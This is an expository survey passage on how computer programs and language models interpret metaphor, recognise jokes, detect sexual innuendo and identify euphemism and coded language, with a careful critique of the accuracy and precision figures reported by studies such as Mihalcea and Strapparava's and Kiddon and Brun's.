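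Suppose the candidates for "stir excitement" include "provoke" and "whip up". Both fit the context, but people also whip up cream, whereas they mostly provoke feelings and reactions. The last step should therefore favour "provoke". Shutova reports an accuracy of 81%. *Metaphor Interpretation Using Paraphrases Extracted from the Web* describes a later method that found its replacements online and did not need WordNet.

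A literal paraphrase can be correct but incomplete. "Reject the accusations" gives the main point of "brush aside the accusations" but loses the suggestion that the speaker considered them trivial. That suggestion may be the most important part of the phrase for a program that measures opinion.

### What the early systems left out

By the early 2010s, programs could find or paraphrase some metaphors in short phrases, usually a verb with its subject or object. Starting with verbs was sensible, since they introduced the metaphor in 164 phrases in the count that Shutova and colleagues cite. But a program that only replaces a verb can't interpret "Iraq was Bush's Vietnam", because the reader has to choose which facts about the Vietnam War apply to the Iraq War.

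Idioms cause a different problem because their meaning often belongs to the whole expression. "Bite the bullet" need not violate a preference, since a person can literally bite a bullet. Replacing "bite" with a more literal verb would also leave "bullet" in the sentence.

The words in a longer metaphor can fit together as they would in a literal sentence. Shutova and colleagues quote the sentence "The wheels of Stalin's regime were well oiled and already turning." Wheels normally turn and often need oil, so a program that checks only the verbs and their subjects would detect nothing unusual. To detect the metaphor, it would have to connect the wheels with the regime. If a writer continued the comparison over several sentences, the program would also have to keep track of the fact that the machine was a government.

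### Language models on metaphor and idiom

A language model's training text contains many examples of common metaphors and idioms in use, so nobody has to enter their meanings by hand. The model can also use the surrounding sentences to explain a whole expression, but its answers may still depend too much on individual words. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ye and colleagues, who tested seven models by substituting words and altering sentence structure. The models' interpretations shifted away from the intended meaning and stayed tied to associations of particular words. Irregular syntax also affected how well the models detected metaphors. Such syntax can confuse people too, so this effect is a sign of a shortcut only where a human reader would still recognise the metaphor easily.

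*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how 211 students and several language models rated 240 sentences, including idioms, slang and ordinary statements. Half were altered versions, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". The students and models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning.

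The researchers first compared average ratings for each type of sentence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, came closest to the students, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. They then measured how far apart each pair of sentences was. If *r*ᵢₖ is the rating of sentence *i* on question *k*, the distance between sentences *i* and *j* is:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = √ Σ (*r*ᵢₖ − *r*ⱼₖ)²

Two sentences are close if they receive similar ratings on all 40 questions. A model could match people's average rating for idioms but still differ from them on which idioms are close. The models matched people less well on closeness, particularly for idioms and slang. Among three Gemma models from Google, the larger ones did not match people noticeably better than the smallest.

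The models' ratings form a different pattern from the students', but this does not show that the models misunderstood the idioms. A model could interpret "bite the bullet" correctly and still rate how concerning it sounds differently from an 18-year-old. Most of the models were also small or several years old, and the test did not include metaphor as a separate category.

### "There is dough in his belly"

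Translation is a more direct test of whether a model can interpret an expression. R'baiti and colleagues tested 19 systems on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, which has far less written training material than English. In Darija, someone with "dough in his belly" is evasive, and someone "cut from a tree" has no family or social ties.

The researchers collected 423 expressions and 1,801 sentences that used figurative language in context. In one task, the systems translated them into English, and another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each translation preserved the meaning. In the other, the systems chose between a literal translation and one that gave the intended meaning. The researchers ran both tasks with and without six worked examples. Some of the results for sentences in context were:

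| Model | Translation, no examples | Translation, six examples | Choice, no examples | Choice, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 66.5% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.18 | 3.89 | 57.9% | 98.2% |
| Atlas-Chat 9B | 2.76 | 2.88 | 52.5% | 71.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the choice task. With six examples, GPT-4.1 rose from 62.1% to 98.0%. Six examples can't have taught it hundreds of Moroccan expressions, so they probably clarified which kind of translation the researchers wanted. They may also have revealed a shortcut. "There is dough in his belly" is strange English, so a model could often find the intended translation by choosing the more natural sentence, without understanding the Darija.

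Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about chance on the choice task even though its translations improved. On the expressions without context, it scored 50.36%, the same as three weaker models. This could happen if all four nearly always chose the same letter, so the low score is weak evidence of how well it knows Darija.

The translations are better evidence, because the model has to produce the meaning itself. The researchers checked 100 translations by GPT-4.1, judged 57 correct and found overly literal wording in 43. For example, GPT-4.1 translated one sentence as "Why is he trying to cover the sun with a sieve?" The intended meaning was that he was trying to hide something obvious. The translation doesn't show whether the model understood this, though an English reader might work it out, especially as the next sentence says that everyone knows the truth.

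Context usually helped. Without examples, GPT-4.1's translations scored 3.13 for isolated expressions and 3.82 for sentences. However, another language model had written most of those sentences from the intended meaning, so they may have contained clearer clues than ordinary conversation.

Models may also have some knowledge of figurative language that carries over between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' internal numbers as the models processed figurative and literal text in one language. They then added the average difference between the figurative and literal text to the models' internal numbers while the models continued a plain sentence in another language. Across 408 comparisons, the share of continuations with the intended kind of figurative language rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gains were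 largest for metaphor, smallest for sarcasm, and generally weak when the models wrote in Bengali.

This suggests that the models represent something common to metaphors in different languages, not just a separate list of expressions for each. But the experiment tested whether the models produced figurative language, not whether they understood it. A model could write more metaphors after such a change and still translate "cut from a tree" word for word.

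## Can a program tell a joke from an ordinary sentence?

Programs could write jokes before they could recognise them. In *Can Computers Create Humor?*, Ritchie (2009) dates what was probably the first joke generator to 1992. It wrote puns such as "This matter is opaque," said Tom obscurely. A more general program, the Joke Analysis and Production Engine (JAPE), soon followed at the University of Edinburgh.

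### Writing a pun by rule

In *A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation* (1994), Binsted and Ritchie showed how the program JAPE could produce a riddle found in a children's joke book. The question is what you would get by crossing a sheep with a kangaroo, and the answer is "a woolly jumper". In British English, a jumper is a sweater.

JAPE has a dictionary that lists a few plain facts about each sense of a word. "Woolly" describes sheep. "Jumper" has two entries, one for a warm garment and one for something that leaps, such as a kangaroo. The program then takes these steps:

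1. It picks a common phrase from the dictionary, here "woolly jumper".
2. It picks a schema, which is a pattern of relations between words. This schema keeps the first word of the phrase and swaps the second for one that sounds the same but has a different meaning.
3. It looks in a list of such pairs and finds the two senses of "jumper".
4. It picks a template, which is a question with gaps: "What do you get when you cross … with …?" This template needs a thing that each word describes, so the program looks up "woolly" and the second sense of "jumper" and finds a sheep and a kangaroo.
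5. It fills the gaps and gives the original phrase as the answer.

With a different template, the same phrase produces "What do you call a sheep that can leap?" A final check removes some failures, such as questions that aren't riddles because their answer is simply correct ("What do you call a cylindrical drink container? A coke can").

The dictionary contained no jokes. Binsted and Ritchie asked volunteers who didn't know JAPE, their program, to write the entries, so that nobody would choose facts with a pun in mind. JAPE produced 188 riddles from them, and two judges rated each one from 0 to 5. The average rating was 1.5, where 1 meant "a joke, but a pathetic one". The better riddles included "What kind of pig can you ignore at a party? A wild bore." *An implemented model of punning riddles* also reports "What do you use to hit a waiting line? A pool queue", which the judges did not count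 as a joke.

JAPE could write puns without being able to recognise them because it started with the answer. It already had the phrase, both senses of "jumper" and the link between them, and only had to write a question around them. A program that reads the finished riddle has to work out that "jumper" is the important word, that it has a second sense, and that the sheep and the kangaroo each account for half of the answer. Binsted and Ritchie say that JAPE does not analyse existing jokes in any way. It also had no measure of quality, so people had to tell good riddles like the wild bore from poor ones like the pool queue.

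### Knock, knock

Taylor and Mazlack (2004), in *Computationally Recognizing Wordplay in Jokes*, made recognition easier by choosing jokes with a fixed form. In a knock-knock joke, the caller gives a name or word, such as "Water", and then uses it in a punchline: "Water you doing tonight?" The program can therefore identify the word to examine, and only has to find a phrase that sounds like "water" and makes sense in its place.

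It searches by replacing letters with others that can sound similar. A table gives each replacement a score, and the program ranks the results by this formula:

similarity = number of unchanged letters + sum of the scores for the replaced letters

Replacing "w" with "wh" scores 0.23, so "whater" scores 4 + 0.23 = 4.23. "Mater" scores 4.44, so the program tries it sooner, but "mater you doing" makes no sense. After two more replacements, the program reaches "whatare", which scores 2 + 3 × 0.23 = 2.69 and splits into "what are". It then accepts the joke if "what are", "what are you" and "are you doing" all occur in a collection of ordinary text.

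Taylor and Mazlack tested the program on 130 new jokes. It found wordplay in 85 of them, but accepted as jokes only 17 of the 122 whose structure it was meant to handle. In three of the 17, the punchline it had worked out made no sense. Most failures came at the last step, because the collection of text was small and lacked the necessary three-word sequences.

The program also rejected 62 of 65 non-jokes. These were difficult examples, since they kept everything except the end of a real joke. "Justin time for dinner", for instance, became "Justin awoke in the middle of the night". But the program rejected 86% of real jokes too, so this is weak evidence that it could tell them apart. Taylor and Mazlack thought that more text might help, but suspected that word sequences might never be enough.

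### Sixteen thousand one-liners

In *Making Computers Laugh*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2005) asked whether a classifier could separate one-sentence jokes of any form from other sentences. To collect the large number of jokes they needed, their program started with ten one-liners and searched the web for pages that contained any of them. It kept only pages whose address included a word such as "joke", "funny" or "humour", and collected the other items from the list in which the known joke appeared. It then repeated the search with the new jokes.

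In two rounds, the program collected about 24,000 one-liners, or about 16,000 after it removed duplicates. Mihalcea and Strapparava checked 200 by hand and found that roughly 9% were not proper one-liners. The program could collect thousands of genuine jokes without examining what made them funny because the people who wrote the web pages had already done the sorting.

For comparison, they used three sets of non-jokes of similar length:

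- headlines from the news agency Reuters, such as "Oil prices slip as refiners shop for bargains";
- proverbs, which are short and memorable like one-liners;
- sentences from the British National Corpus, chosen because they shared words with the jokes.

Mihalcea and Strapparava tried two kinds of evidence, the style of each sentence and the words in it. They measured style with three features. The first used a pronouncing dictionary to count alliteration and rhyme, and finds two matches in "Infants don't enjoy infancy like adults do adultery." The second looked for antonyms, such as "clean" and "cluttered", and the third for sexual vocabulary, which they called adult slang. To test the words, they gave them to naive Bayes and support vector machine classifiers like those used on film reviews.

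Each test had equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Evidence | Against headlines | Against corpus sentences | Against proverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliteration | 74.3% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Antonyms | 55.7% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Adult slang | 52.7% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
| All three style features | 76.7% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Words, naive Bayes | 96.7% | 73.2% | 84.8% |
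| Words, support vector machine | 96.1% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Words and style together | 97.0% | 79.2% | 84.8% |

### The same jokes, different scores

Every column uses the same jokes and only the non-jokes change, yet the accuracy of naive Bayes varies by more than 23 points. Much of what the classifiers detected must therefore have been the difference between one-liners and the particular kind of writing they were compared with.

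*Learning to Laugh (Automatically)* (Mihalcea and Strapparava, 2006) reports that 8,323 of 16,000 one-liners contained alliteration, compared with only 555 of 16,000 headlines. A program that called every alliterative sentence a joke would classify 74% of these sentences correctly, though it would miss nearly half of the jokes. It would score well mainly because headlines rarely alliterate. Proverbs often do (6,889 of them), so the same rule would separate jokes from proverbs barely better than guessing.

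The words reveal the subject as well as the style. "You" occurs in more than a quarter of the one-liners, which often mention men, women, drink and lawyers. A sentence about refiners and oil prices is easy to rule out as a joke. The corpus sentences were harder to rule out because Mihalcea and Strapparava had chosen them to resemble the jokes in vocabulary.

They also measured how similarly the collections used the 100 most common words in the jokes. The second column below shows these similarities, scaled so that the highest between any two collections is 1. The table includes a fourth set of non-jokes from the 2006 paper, consisting of common-sense statements such as "A file is used for keeping documents."

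| Non-jokes | Similarity to the one-liners | Accuracy of naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus sentences | 1.00 | 73.2% |
| Commonsense statements | 0.84 | 82.4% |
| Proverbs | 0.77 | 84.8% |
| Headlines | 0.44 | 96.7% |

The less the non-jokes resembled the jokes, the better the classifier did. Sentence length may also have helped. In *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023) found that the jokes in a version of this collection averaged 14.8 words, while the non-jokes, with all four kinds mixed together, averaged 10.3. A longer sentence has more chances to contain alliteration or a pair of antonyms.

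Mihalcea and Strapparava tested whether their choice of non-jokes had distorted the results. When they drew non-jokes at random from all the sets, the support vector machine scored 79.2%, close to its score on corpus sentences alone. They concluded that the choice had not introduced a bias. But a mixture of headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences still differs from one-liners in genre and subject, and a classifier can learn several such differences at once.

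### "Beauty is in the eye of the beer holder"

The one-liners included "Beauty is in the eye of the beer holder", and the proverbs included "Beauty is in the eye of the beholder." The first seven words are identical, so they add the same amount to each sentence's naive Bayes score. The classifier can tell the two apart only by the weights of "beer" and "holder" in one and "beholder" in the other.

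The classifier could easily get both right, because "beer" is one of the words that Mihalcea and Strapparava found to be typical of one-liners. But "The holder of beer is in the beauty eye" contains exactly the same words as the joke, so it would get the same score. A reader who enjoys the joke hears "beholder" in "beer holder", remembers the proverb, and knows that people who have been drinking may find others more attractive, but the classifier uses none of this.

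### What the classifiers lacked

Accuracy stopped rising after the classifiers had seen about 10,000 jokes and as many non-jokes. Mihalcea and Strapparava concluded that more examples would probably not help and that the programs needed better features. To find out which, they took 50 corpus sentences, each with the one-liner closest to it in vocabulary, and asked what made the one-liner funny when the ordinary sentence wasn't. Many jokes had more than one source of humour:

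- About half relied on irony at the expense of the speaker, the listener or a profession, as in "Criminal lawyer is a redundancy."
- Half relied on common sense. "I like kids, but I don't think I could eat a whole one" is funny because people don't eat children.
- 22% reinterpreted an idiom, as in "I used to have an open mind, but my brains kept falling out."
- 20% relied on a word with two meanings, as in "Change is inevitable, except from a vending machine."
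- 10% set whole phrases against each other, such as being told to "go to hell" and looking forward to the trip.

With only 50 jokes, these percentages are rough, and the last one represents about five jokes. Still, the list is close to what a reader had to supply in the earlier examples of sarcasm and metaphor. Mihalcea and Strapparava also point out that "I like chicken, but I don't think I could eat a whole one" isn't funny, although the only change is from "kids" to "chicken". A classifier might have learned that "kids" is more common in jokes than "chicken", but not why the change matters here.

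### The case for calling it a success

Mihalcea and Strapparava considered a deep comprehension of humour too ambitious for the computers of the time, and asked only whether automatic classification could separate humorous from non-humorous text. Their word-based classifiers did better than guessing on every set, including the sentences chosen to share vocabulary with the jokes. They knew of no earlier result of this kind.

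They also tried a harder test in which only a quarter of the sentences were jokes, so a program could score 75% by labelling every sentence as not a joke. Naive Bayes scored 96.2% against headlines, 87.9% against proverbs and 81.6% against corpus sentences. The last figure is a modest gain over 75%, but it shows that the classifier had found some real regularities in how people write one-liners.

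Sjöbergh and Araki (2007) soon improved on the score for ordinary sentences. In *Recognizing Humor Without Recognizing Meaning*, they reached 85% when distinguishing jokes from sentences in the British National Corpus. Their features included the words a sentence shared with known jokes or common idioms and the number of ambiguous words it contained. As their title makes clear, they did not regard this as evidence that the program understood anything.

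Ritchie accepts that such programs can guess much better than chance whether a text is a joke, but he objects that they detect features that tend to accompany humour, not what causes it. A sentence could mention a lawyer, contain a negation and use several gloomy words without being funny. The objection is fair, and it matters most if someone wants to use the classifier to write jokes or to judge sentences unlike those in its training data.

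A practical program may not need a joke recogniser. In *Technologies That Make You Smile*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2006) describe an email program that adds a suitable one-liner to the end of a message. It compares the message's vocabulary with that of the 16,000 collected jokes and picks the closest match. A separate classifier is meant to keep jokes out of sad messages.

### Making the non-jokes harder

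Winters and Delobelle (2020) later tested the effect of the non-jokes directly in *Dutch Humor Detection by Generating Negative Examples*. They collected 3,235 Dutch jokes and compared them with headlines, proverbs and altered versions of the jokes. A program made the altered versions by replacing some words with others of the same grammatical type from elsewhere in the joke collection. In one riddle, the answer to what is green and sticks to the wall is "Kermit de sticker", a pun on the Dutch for "frog". In the altered version, the answer to what is green and telephones on the wall is "Kermit the Spider".

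Two kinds of neural network were about 94% accurate at telling jokes from headlines and proverbs. At telling jokes from the altered jokes, they were about 47% accurate, no better than guessing. These non-jokes used the same vocabulary and sentence structure as the jokes, so the networks had no differences they could use to tell them apart.

RobBERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of Dutch text, did much better. After further training on each task, it scored 98.8% at telling jokes from headlines, 99.6% at telling them from proverbs and 89.2% at telling them from the altered jokes. Some of its errors with the altered jokes were excusable, because the program that altered them had changed only a word or two and left them slightly funny.

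Winters and Delobelle then ran the headlines and proverbs through the version trained on altered jokes, which labelled 93% of the headlines and 73% of the proverbs as jokes. Most of the altered jokes were nonsense, so the model had probably learned to pick out text that made sense, as headlines do. Although it had scored 89% on a harder test, it had not learned to recognise jokes in general.

People can make better non-jokes than a program that swaps words at random. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* describes a collection that pairs headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* with serious versions edited by people. Both versions make sense and share nearly all their words, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic or by spotting nonsense.

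The 16,000 one-liners nevertheless remained a standard test for years. Baranov and colleagues trained classifiers on this and other collections of jokes, then tested each classifier on the collections it hadn't seen. The classifiers did well on their own collection, but their results on the others varied widely. Training on several types of humour helped more than training on a larger number of jokes. On several collections, a modern neural network did no better than a naive Bayes classifier based on single words.

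Baranov and colleagues also asked two language models, ChatGPT and Flan-UL2, to identify jokes without training them on any of the collections. The models did not beat the specialised classifiers on individual collections but were competitive across them. Their results were also more consistent on other kinds of text, including dialogue from novels and television series, where many of the trained classifiers labelled more passages as jokes than the researchers expected.

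## Can a program detect sexual innuendo?

Sexual slang helped the joke classifiers a little, but it doesn't help detect a double entendre, whose words are usually ordinary. In *That's What She Said*, Kiddon and Brun (2011) studied one type of these jokes, which the television series *The Office* had recently made popular again. In their example, Aaron says of his evening basketball practice, "I was trying all night, but I just could not get it in!" Betty answers, "That's what she said," which makes his remark sound sexual.

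Their program, DEviaNT (Double Entendre via Noun Transfer), reads one sentence at a time and decides whether Betty's reply would be funny after it. It doesn't have to explain the joke or identify the words that create it. Kiddon and Brun chose this narrow task because they thought recognising double entendres in general would require a deep understanding of language and culture.

### Bananas, doors and erotic fiction

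Kiddon and Brun treated the joke as a kind of metaphor, in which words from an innocent domain also fit an erotic one. They had two hypotheses about which sentences would work:

- The sentence contains a noun that could be a euphemism for a sexually explicit noun. "Banana" is more promising than "door".
- The sentence has a structure that is common in erotic writing, such as "[subject] stuck [object] in" or "[subject] could eat [object] all day".

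To measure both, they used the Brown corpus, which has 57,000 sentences of ordinary writing, and 1.5 million sentences of erotica from a website. They also listed 76 nouns that people use mainly in sexual contexts. When looking for euphemisms, they used only 61 of these nouns, leaving out words for people because these jokes rarely disguise them.

The noun score relies on selectional preference. For each noun, the program counts the adjectives that modify it in the two collections, and gives more weight to adjectives that are distinctive. It then compares this list of weights with the list for each of the 61 explicit nouns. If **a**(*n*) is the list for noun *n*, the score is the highest similarity it finds:

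NS(*n*) = max cos( **a**(*n*), **a**(*m*) ), over all explicit nouns *m*

Suppose there are only three adjectives, "hard", "thick" and "open", and an explicit noun has the weights (3, 4, 0) for them. If "rod" has the weights (4, 3, 0), its cosine similarity to the explicit noun is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. If "door" has (0, 3, 4), its similarity is 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. In the real data, "rod" and "meat" were among the nouns with high scores. A noun that occurred fewer than 200 times, or fewer than 50 times with an adjective, got a fixed score of 10⁻⁷, lower than any similarity the program had measured.

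The other two scores use *E*, the set of erotic sentences that contain at least one explicit noun. The adjective score is simple:

AS(*a*) = relative frequency of adjective *a* in *E*

"Hot" and "wet" score highly, but so could any adjective that is common everywhere, because the formula doesn't compare *E* with ordinary writing.

The verb score does make that comparison. It applies to a phrase, which runs from the nearest noun or pronoun before the verb to the nearest one after it. If *B* is the set of sentences in the Brown corpus, and the two sets count as equally likely, the score is the probability that a sentence containing phrase *v* is erotic:

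VS(*v*) = P(*v* | *E*) ÷ [ P(*v* | *E*) + P(*v* | *B*) ]

A hypothetical phrase that occurs in 30 of every 100,000 erotic sentences and 10 of every 100,000 ordinary ones would score 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75. In Aaron's remark, the phrase around "get" would be "I just could not get it", which stops just before "in", the word the joke depends on.

DEviaNT averages each kind of score over the sentence. It also uses yes-or-no features, such as whether the sentence mentions a body part or contains a verb that never occurs in *E*. A last group of features, which Kiddon and Brun called basic structure, covers the sentence's length and punctuation, its grammatical subject, and how many pronouns, verbs and other parts of speech it contains.

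Averaging loses information that a reader would use. DEviaNT correctly flagged the innuendo in "Don't you think these buns are a little too big for this meat?" A reader gets the joke by working out what the buns and the meat might stand for and why their sizes matter, while the program only detects that the sentence's nouns, on average, are used with the same adjectives as explicit nouns.

### A hundred to one against speaking

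Kiddon and Brun trained a support vector machine on these features, using 2,001 jokes from a website where users submitted "that's what she said" stories and 2,001 other sentences. The other sentences came in equal parts from a site for racy text messages, short personal stories about people's love lives, and quotations from famous speakers and films. The researchers wanted some of the non-jokes to resemble the jokes, so that the program couldn't succeed just by detecting talk about sex.

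They cared much more about precision than recall, because someone who makes this joke at the wrong moment may offend people, while nobody notices a joke that someone didn't make. They therefore set the penalty for a false alarm at 100 times the penalty for a missed joke. If *p* is the probability that the joke would work, the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − *p*) for speaking and *p* for staying silent, so speaking is better only when *p* is above 100/101, or about 99%. They applied these penalties with a method called MetaCost, which relabels the training examples and then trains the classifier on the new labels.

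The test set had 262 new jokes and 20,700 other sentences from the same sources. Kiddon and Brun compared DEviaNT with seven other classifiers, including a version of it that used only the basic structure features. The other six used the words themselves, and the most precise of these was a support vector machine trained on single words without the penalty. The table shows the results for the sentences these classifiers classified with the most confidence. The recall figures are calculated from the 262 jokes.

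| Classifier | Surest sentences | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEviaNT | 28 | 20 | 71.4% | 7.6% |
| Basic structure only | 16 | 11 | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| Single words | 130 | 77 | 59.2% | 29.4% |

DEviaNT's precision may be slightly better than the table shows. Two of its eight false alarms, including "Yes give me all the cream and he's gone", were good openings for the joke, although they came from the supposedly joke-free data. Counting them as correct would raise its precision to 79%.

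### What the 28 sentences show

Kiddon and Brun concluded that the features based on euphemism and erotic structure had improved precision, but the comparison with the basic-structure version offers little support for this. If that version had got one more of its 16 sentences right, it would have reached 75% and beaten DEviaNT. It used no information about erotica, so sentence length, pronouns and parts of speech may account for most of DEviaNT's precision.

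However, DEviaNT found nine more jokes than the simpler version, including jokes with euphemistic nouns, like the one about the buns, that the simpler version could not find. This shows that the noun scores contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

Even the 12-point lead over the word-based classifier is uncertain. If the two were equally precise, samples of 28 and 130 sentences would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The word-based classifier also found almost four times as many jokes, so its F1 score at this setting would be 39%, compared with 14% for DEviaNT. Kiddon and Brun had said in advance that they would sacrifice recall, so the F1 score isn't a fair measure of what they set out to do. The score still matters to anyone who wants to find most of the innuendo in a text, because DEviaNT missed 242 of the 262 jokes.

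### Where 99.5% came from

Kiddon and Brun argued that 71.4% looks low only because jokes were so rare in the test, and that on equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes the precision would be 99.5%. Their counts are enough to check this. DEviaNT flagged 20 of the 262 jokes, a rate of 7.63%, and 8 of the 20,700 other sentences, a rate of 0.039%. If jokes make up a share *s* of the text, then:

precision = 0.0763*s* ÷ [ 0.0763*s* + 0.00039(1 − *s*) ]

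Cutting the 20,700 other sentences to a random 262 would leave only 0.1 false alarms on average. Precision would then be 20 ÷ 20.1, or 99.5%. The program would have far fewer chances to make a false alarm, but it would be no better at recognising jokes.

The same calculation flatters the other classifiers too, and gives much lower figures when jokes are rarer:

| Share of jokes in the text | DEviaNT | Basic structure only | Single words |
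|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 80, as in the test | 71.4% | 68.8% | 59.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 (invented) | 16.5% | 14.8% | 10.3% |

Kiddon and Brun say that the vast majority of everyday sentences would not work as jokes, so the bottom row is probably closer to real use than the top one. The bottom row may be too pessimistic, since many of the test's non-jokes were racier than ordinary conversation. Eight false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

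News reports confused precision with accuracy. Aron's *That's what she said*, written for *New Scientist*, described the system as "around 70% accurate". It correctly called the 99.5% figure precision, but attributed the lower figure to a shortage of jokes in the training data, when the training data was perfectly balanced and the imbalance was in the test. PhysOrg's *Computer program understands the 'that's what she said' joke* (2011) reported "around 72% accuracy" and said the researchers believed they could increase this to 99.5%, which turned a calculation about a different mix of sentences into a forecast of a better program.

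In an interview with WNYC Studios, Aron offered another explanation for the 99.5%, saying that the researchers had 1.5 million erotic sentences and only about 60,000 regular ones. Those two collections were used to calculate the word scores, and their sizes have nothing to do with that figure.

DEviaNT's accuracy in the actual test was 98.81%, if its 28 highest-confidence sentences are counted as the ones it flagged. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 98.75%. On data split evenly between jokes and other sentences, DEviaNT would classify only 54% of sentences correctly, because it would still miss more than nine jokes in ten. The word-based classifier would get 65% right.

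### The missing check for innocence

"That's what she said" is a joke only if the original remark was innocent. If the first speaker had been talking about sex, the reply would reveal no second meaning. Kiddon and Brun acknowledged that a full solution would have to check for this, but they assumed that every test sentence came from a non-erotic context and left the check to future work.

The assumption is doubtful even for their own data, since some of the non-jokes came from stories about people's love lives. A sentence from one of those stories could use the same words as a joke but not be one, because its sexual meaning is already plain. DEviaNT's input includes neither the story nor the basketball practice, so it would give Aaron's sentence the same score in both settings.

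In a "that's what she said" joke, the first speaker usually doesn't intend the sexual meaning, and someone else supplies it. Deliberate innuendo, such as an invitation to see some etchings, depends on what the speaker meant. DEviaNT doesn't assess this, which limits what it can detect outside the joke.

### Later work on neighbouring problems

Little research on double entendre has appeared since 2011. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well language models detect sexual double entendres. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) compares models' explanations of several forms of joke, from simple puns to topical humour, but not innuendo. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that involve only part of the problem.

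De Ponte (2026), in *Jokes Aside*, describes Goofer, a 2019 program by Winters and colleagues that also scores words for how sexual they are. It writes jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z". One of its five measures compares a word's frequency in erotic text with its frequency in general use, which avoids the weakness in DEviaNT's adjective score. Goofer uses the result to estimate how inappropriate a joke's second meaning is. People found 11.4% of its jokes funny, compared with 27.4% of human-written jokes of the same form.

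De Ponte left out the sexual measure and replaced some of the others with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how people use words. The new measures were no better at predicting how people rated the jokes. However, higher-rated jokes tended to have two readings that fitted about equally well. This balance is relevant to double entendre, but DEviaNT's scores measure only the erotic side.

Other programs look for sexual content, whether or not the text also has an innocent meaning. Clérice (2023), in *Detecting Sexual Content at the Sentence Level in First Millennium Latin Texts*, trained neural networks on 2,516 sentences with sexual content, mostly examples from a scholarly book on Latin sexual vocabulary. Some sentences used explicit words. Others used an ordinary word metaphorically, as when the poet Martial describes the "column" that hangs from a man called Titius. Still others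 used a figure of speech invented for the occasion, which a search for known words can't easily find.

The best network had a precision of 70.6% and a recall of 86.3%, and every network Clérice tried did better than a simple word search. The precision can't be compared with DEviaNT's nearly identical figure, because precision depends on how common the target sentences are in each test. The overall scores combine the three kinds of sentence, so they don't show how well the network handled the invented figures of speech.

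*The Naughtyformer* (2022) describes neural networks that sort jokes from three forums on the website Reddit, with news articles as the non-jokes. The best network was right 87.7% of the time. This score is weak evidence that the networks can detect innuendo, because a joke can be dirty without having a double meaning, and news articles are easy to tell from jokes, as the earlier experiments with Reuters headlines showed.

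Song lyrics come closer, because reggaeton often uses slang and double entendres that a list of explicit words would miss. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) gave a GPT model extra training on 100 Spanish-language songs labelled by an expert. After a round of corrections based on its earlier errors, the model reached 87% accuracy on a test of 30 songs. In a separate comparison of 49 songs, its labels matched the expert's on 29 (59.2%), compared with 27 (55.1%) for standard ChatGPT. Many of the lyrics were openly sexual, and the results don't separate these from the lyrics that depended on a double meaning.

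### Euphemisms and coded language

Researchers have done more work on euphemism. *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark* (Poh, Sammartino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "pull the plug", which can mean unplugging a device, cancelling a project or ending a patient's life support. Only the last is a euphemism, and a program has to use context to tell which meaning the writer intends.

Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could tell if a marked term in an English or Turkish sentence was euphemistic or literal. The terms covered death, employment, sexual activity and other sensitive subjects. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.75, slightly below the 0.77 of XLM-R, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task.

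In one set of English sentences, GPT-4o labelled 64% of the uses euphemistic, although only 52% were. A program with the same tendency would detect innuendo poorly in ordinary conversation, where nearly every sentence is innocent and false alarms can outnumber real cases even at a low rate.

The smaller model's errors show how much innuendo can depend on culture. After training on Turkish euphemisms, it consistently misclassified "second base", an English euphemism for a stage of sexual activity. The expression comes from baseball, and Turkish has no similar way of describing sex in terms of sport.

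These tests still leave out the difficulty of a double entendre, which is that it keeps two meanings in play. A person who says that a relative "passed away" means one thing and wants everyone to understand it. But the vicar's request for a weekend "substitute" is funny because both meanings are available at once, so a test that requires a program to choose between "euphemistic" and "literal" has no right answer for it.

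Some people use indirect wording to get past social media filters. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two annotators label 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Of these, 44.8% contained coded language about sex, drugs, self-harm or other sensitive subjects. The researchers gave three language models four worked examples and asked them to find the coded posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 82.2% of the posts correctly, DeepSeek V4 79.8% and GPT-5.4 78.5%. Two classifiers trained on the words or letter sequences in labelled posts reached only about 68%.

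Like DEviaNT, GPT-5.4 was better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every case. Its precision on coded posts was 87.9% and its recall was 60.3%. It caught 65% of the posts that used euphemism, roundabout description or deliberate vagueness, and 73% of those that used metaphor or a closely associated word. Giving the model a detailed list of the ways people disguise meanings raised these figures to 76% and 93%. It was less successful at locating the coded words, and without the list it found only 48% of the expressions the annotators had marked.

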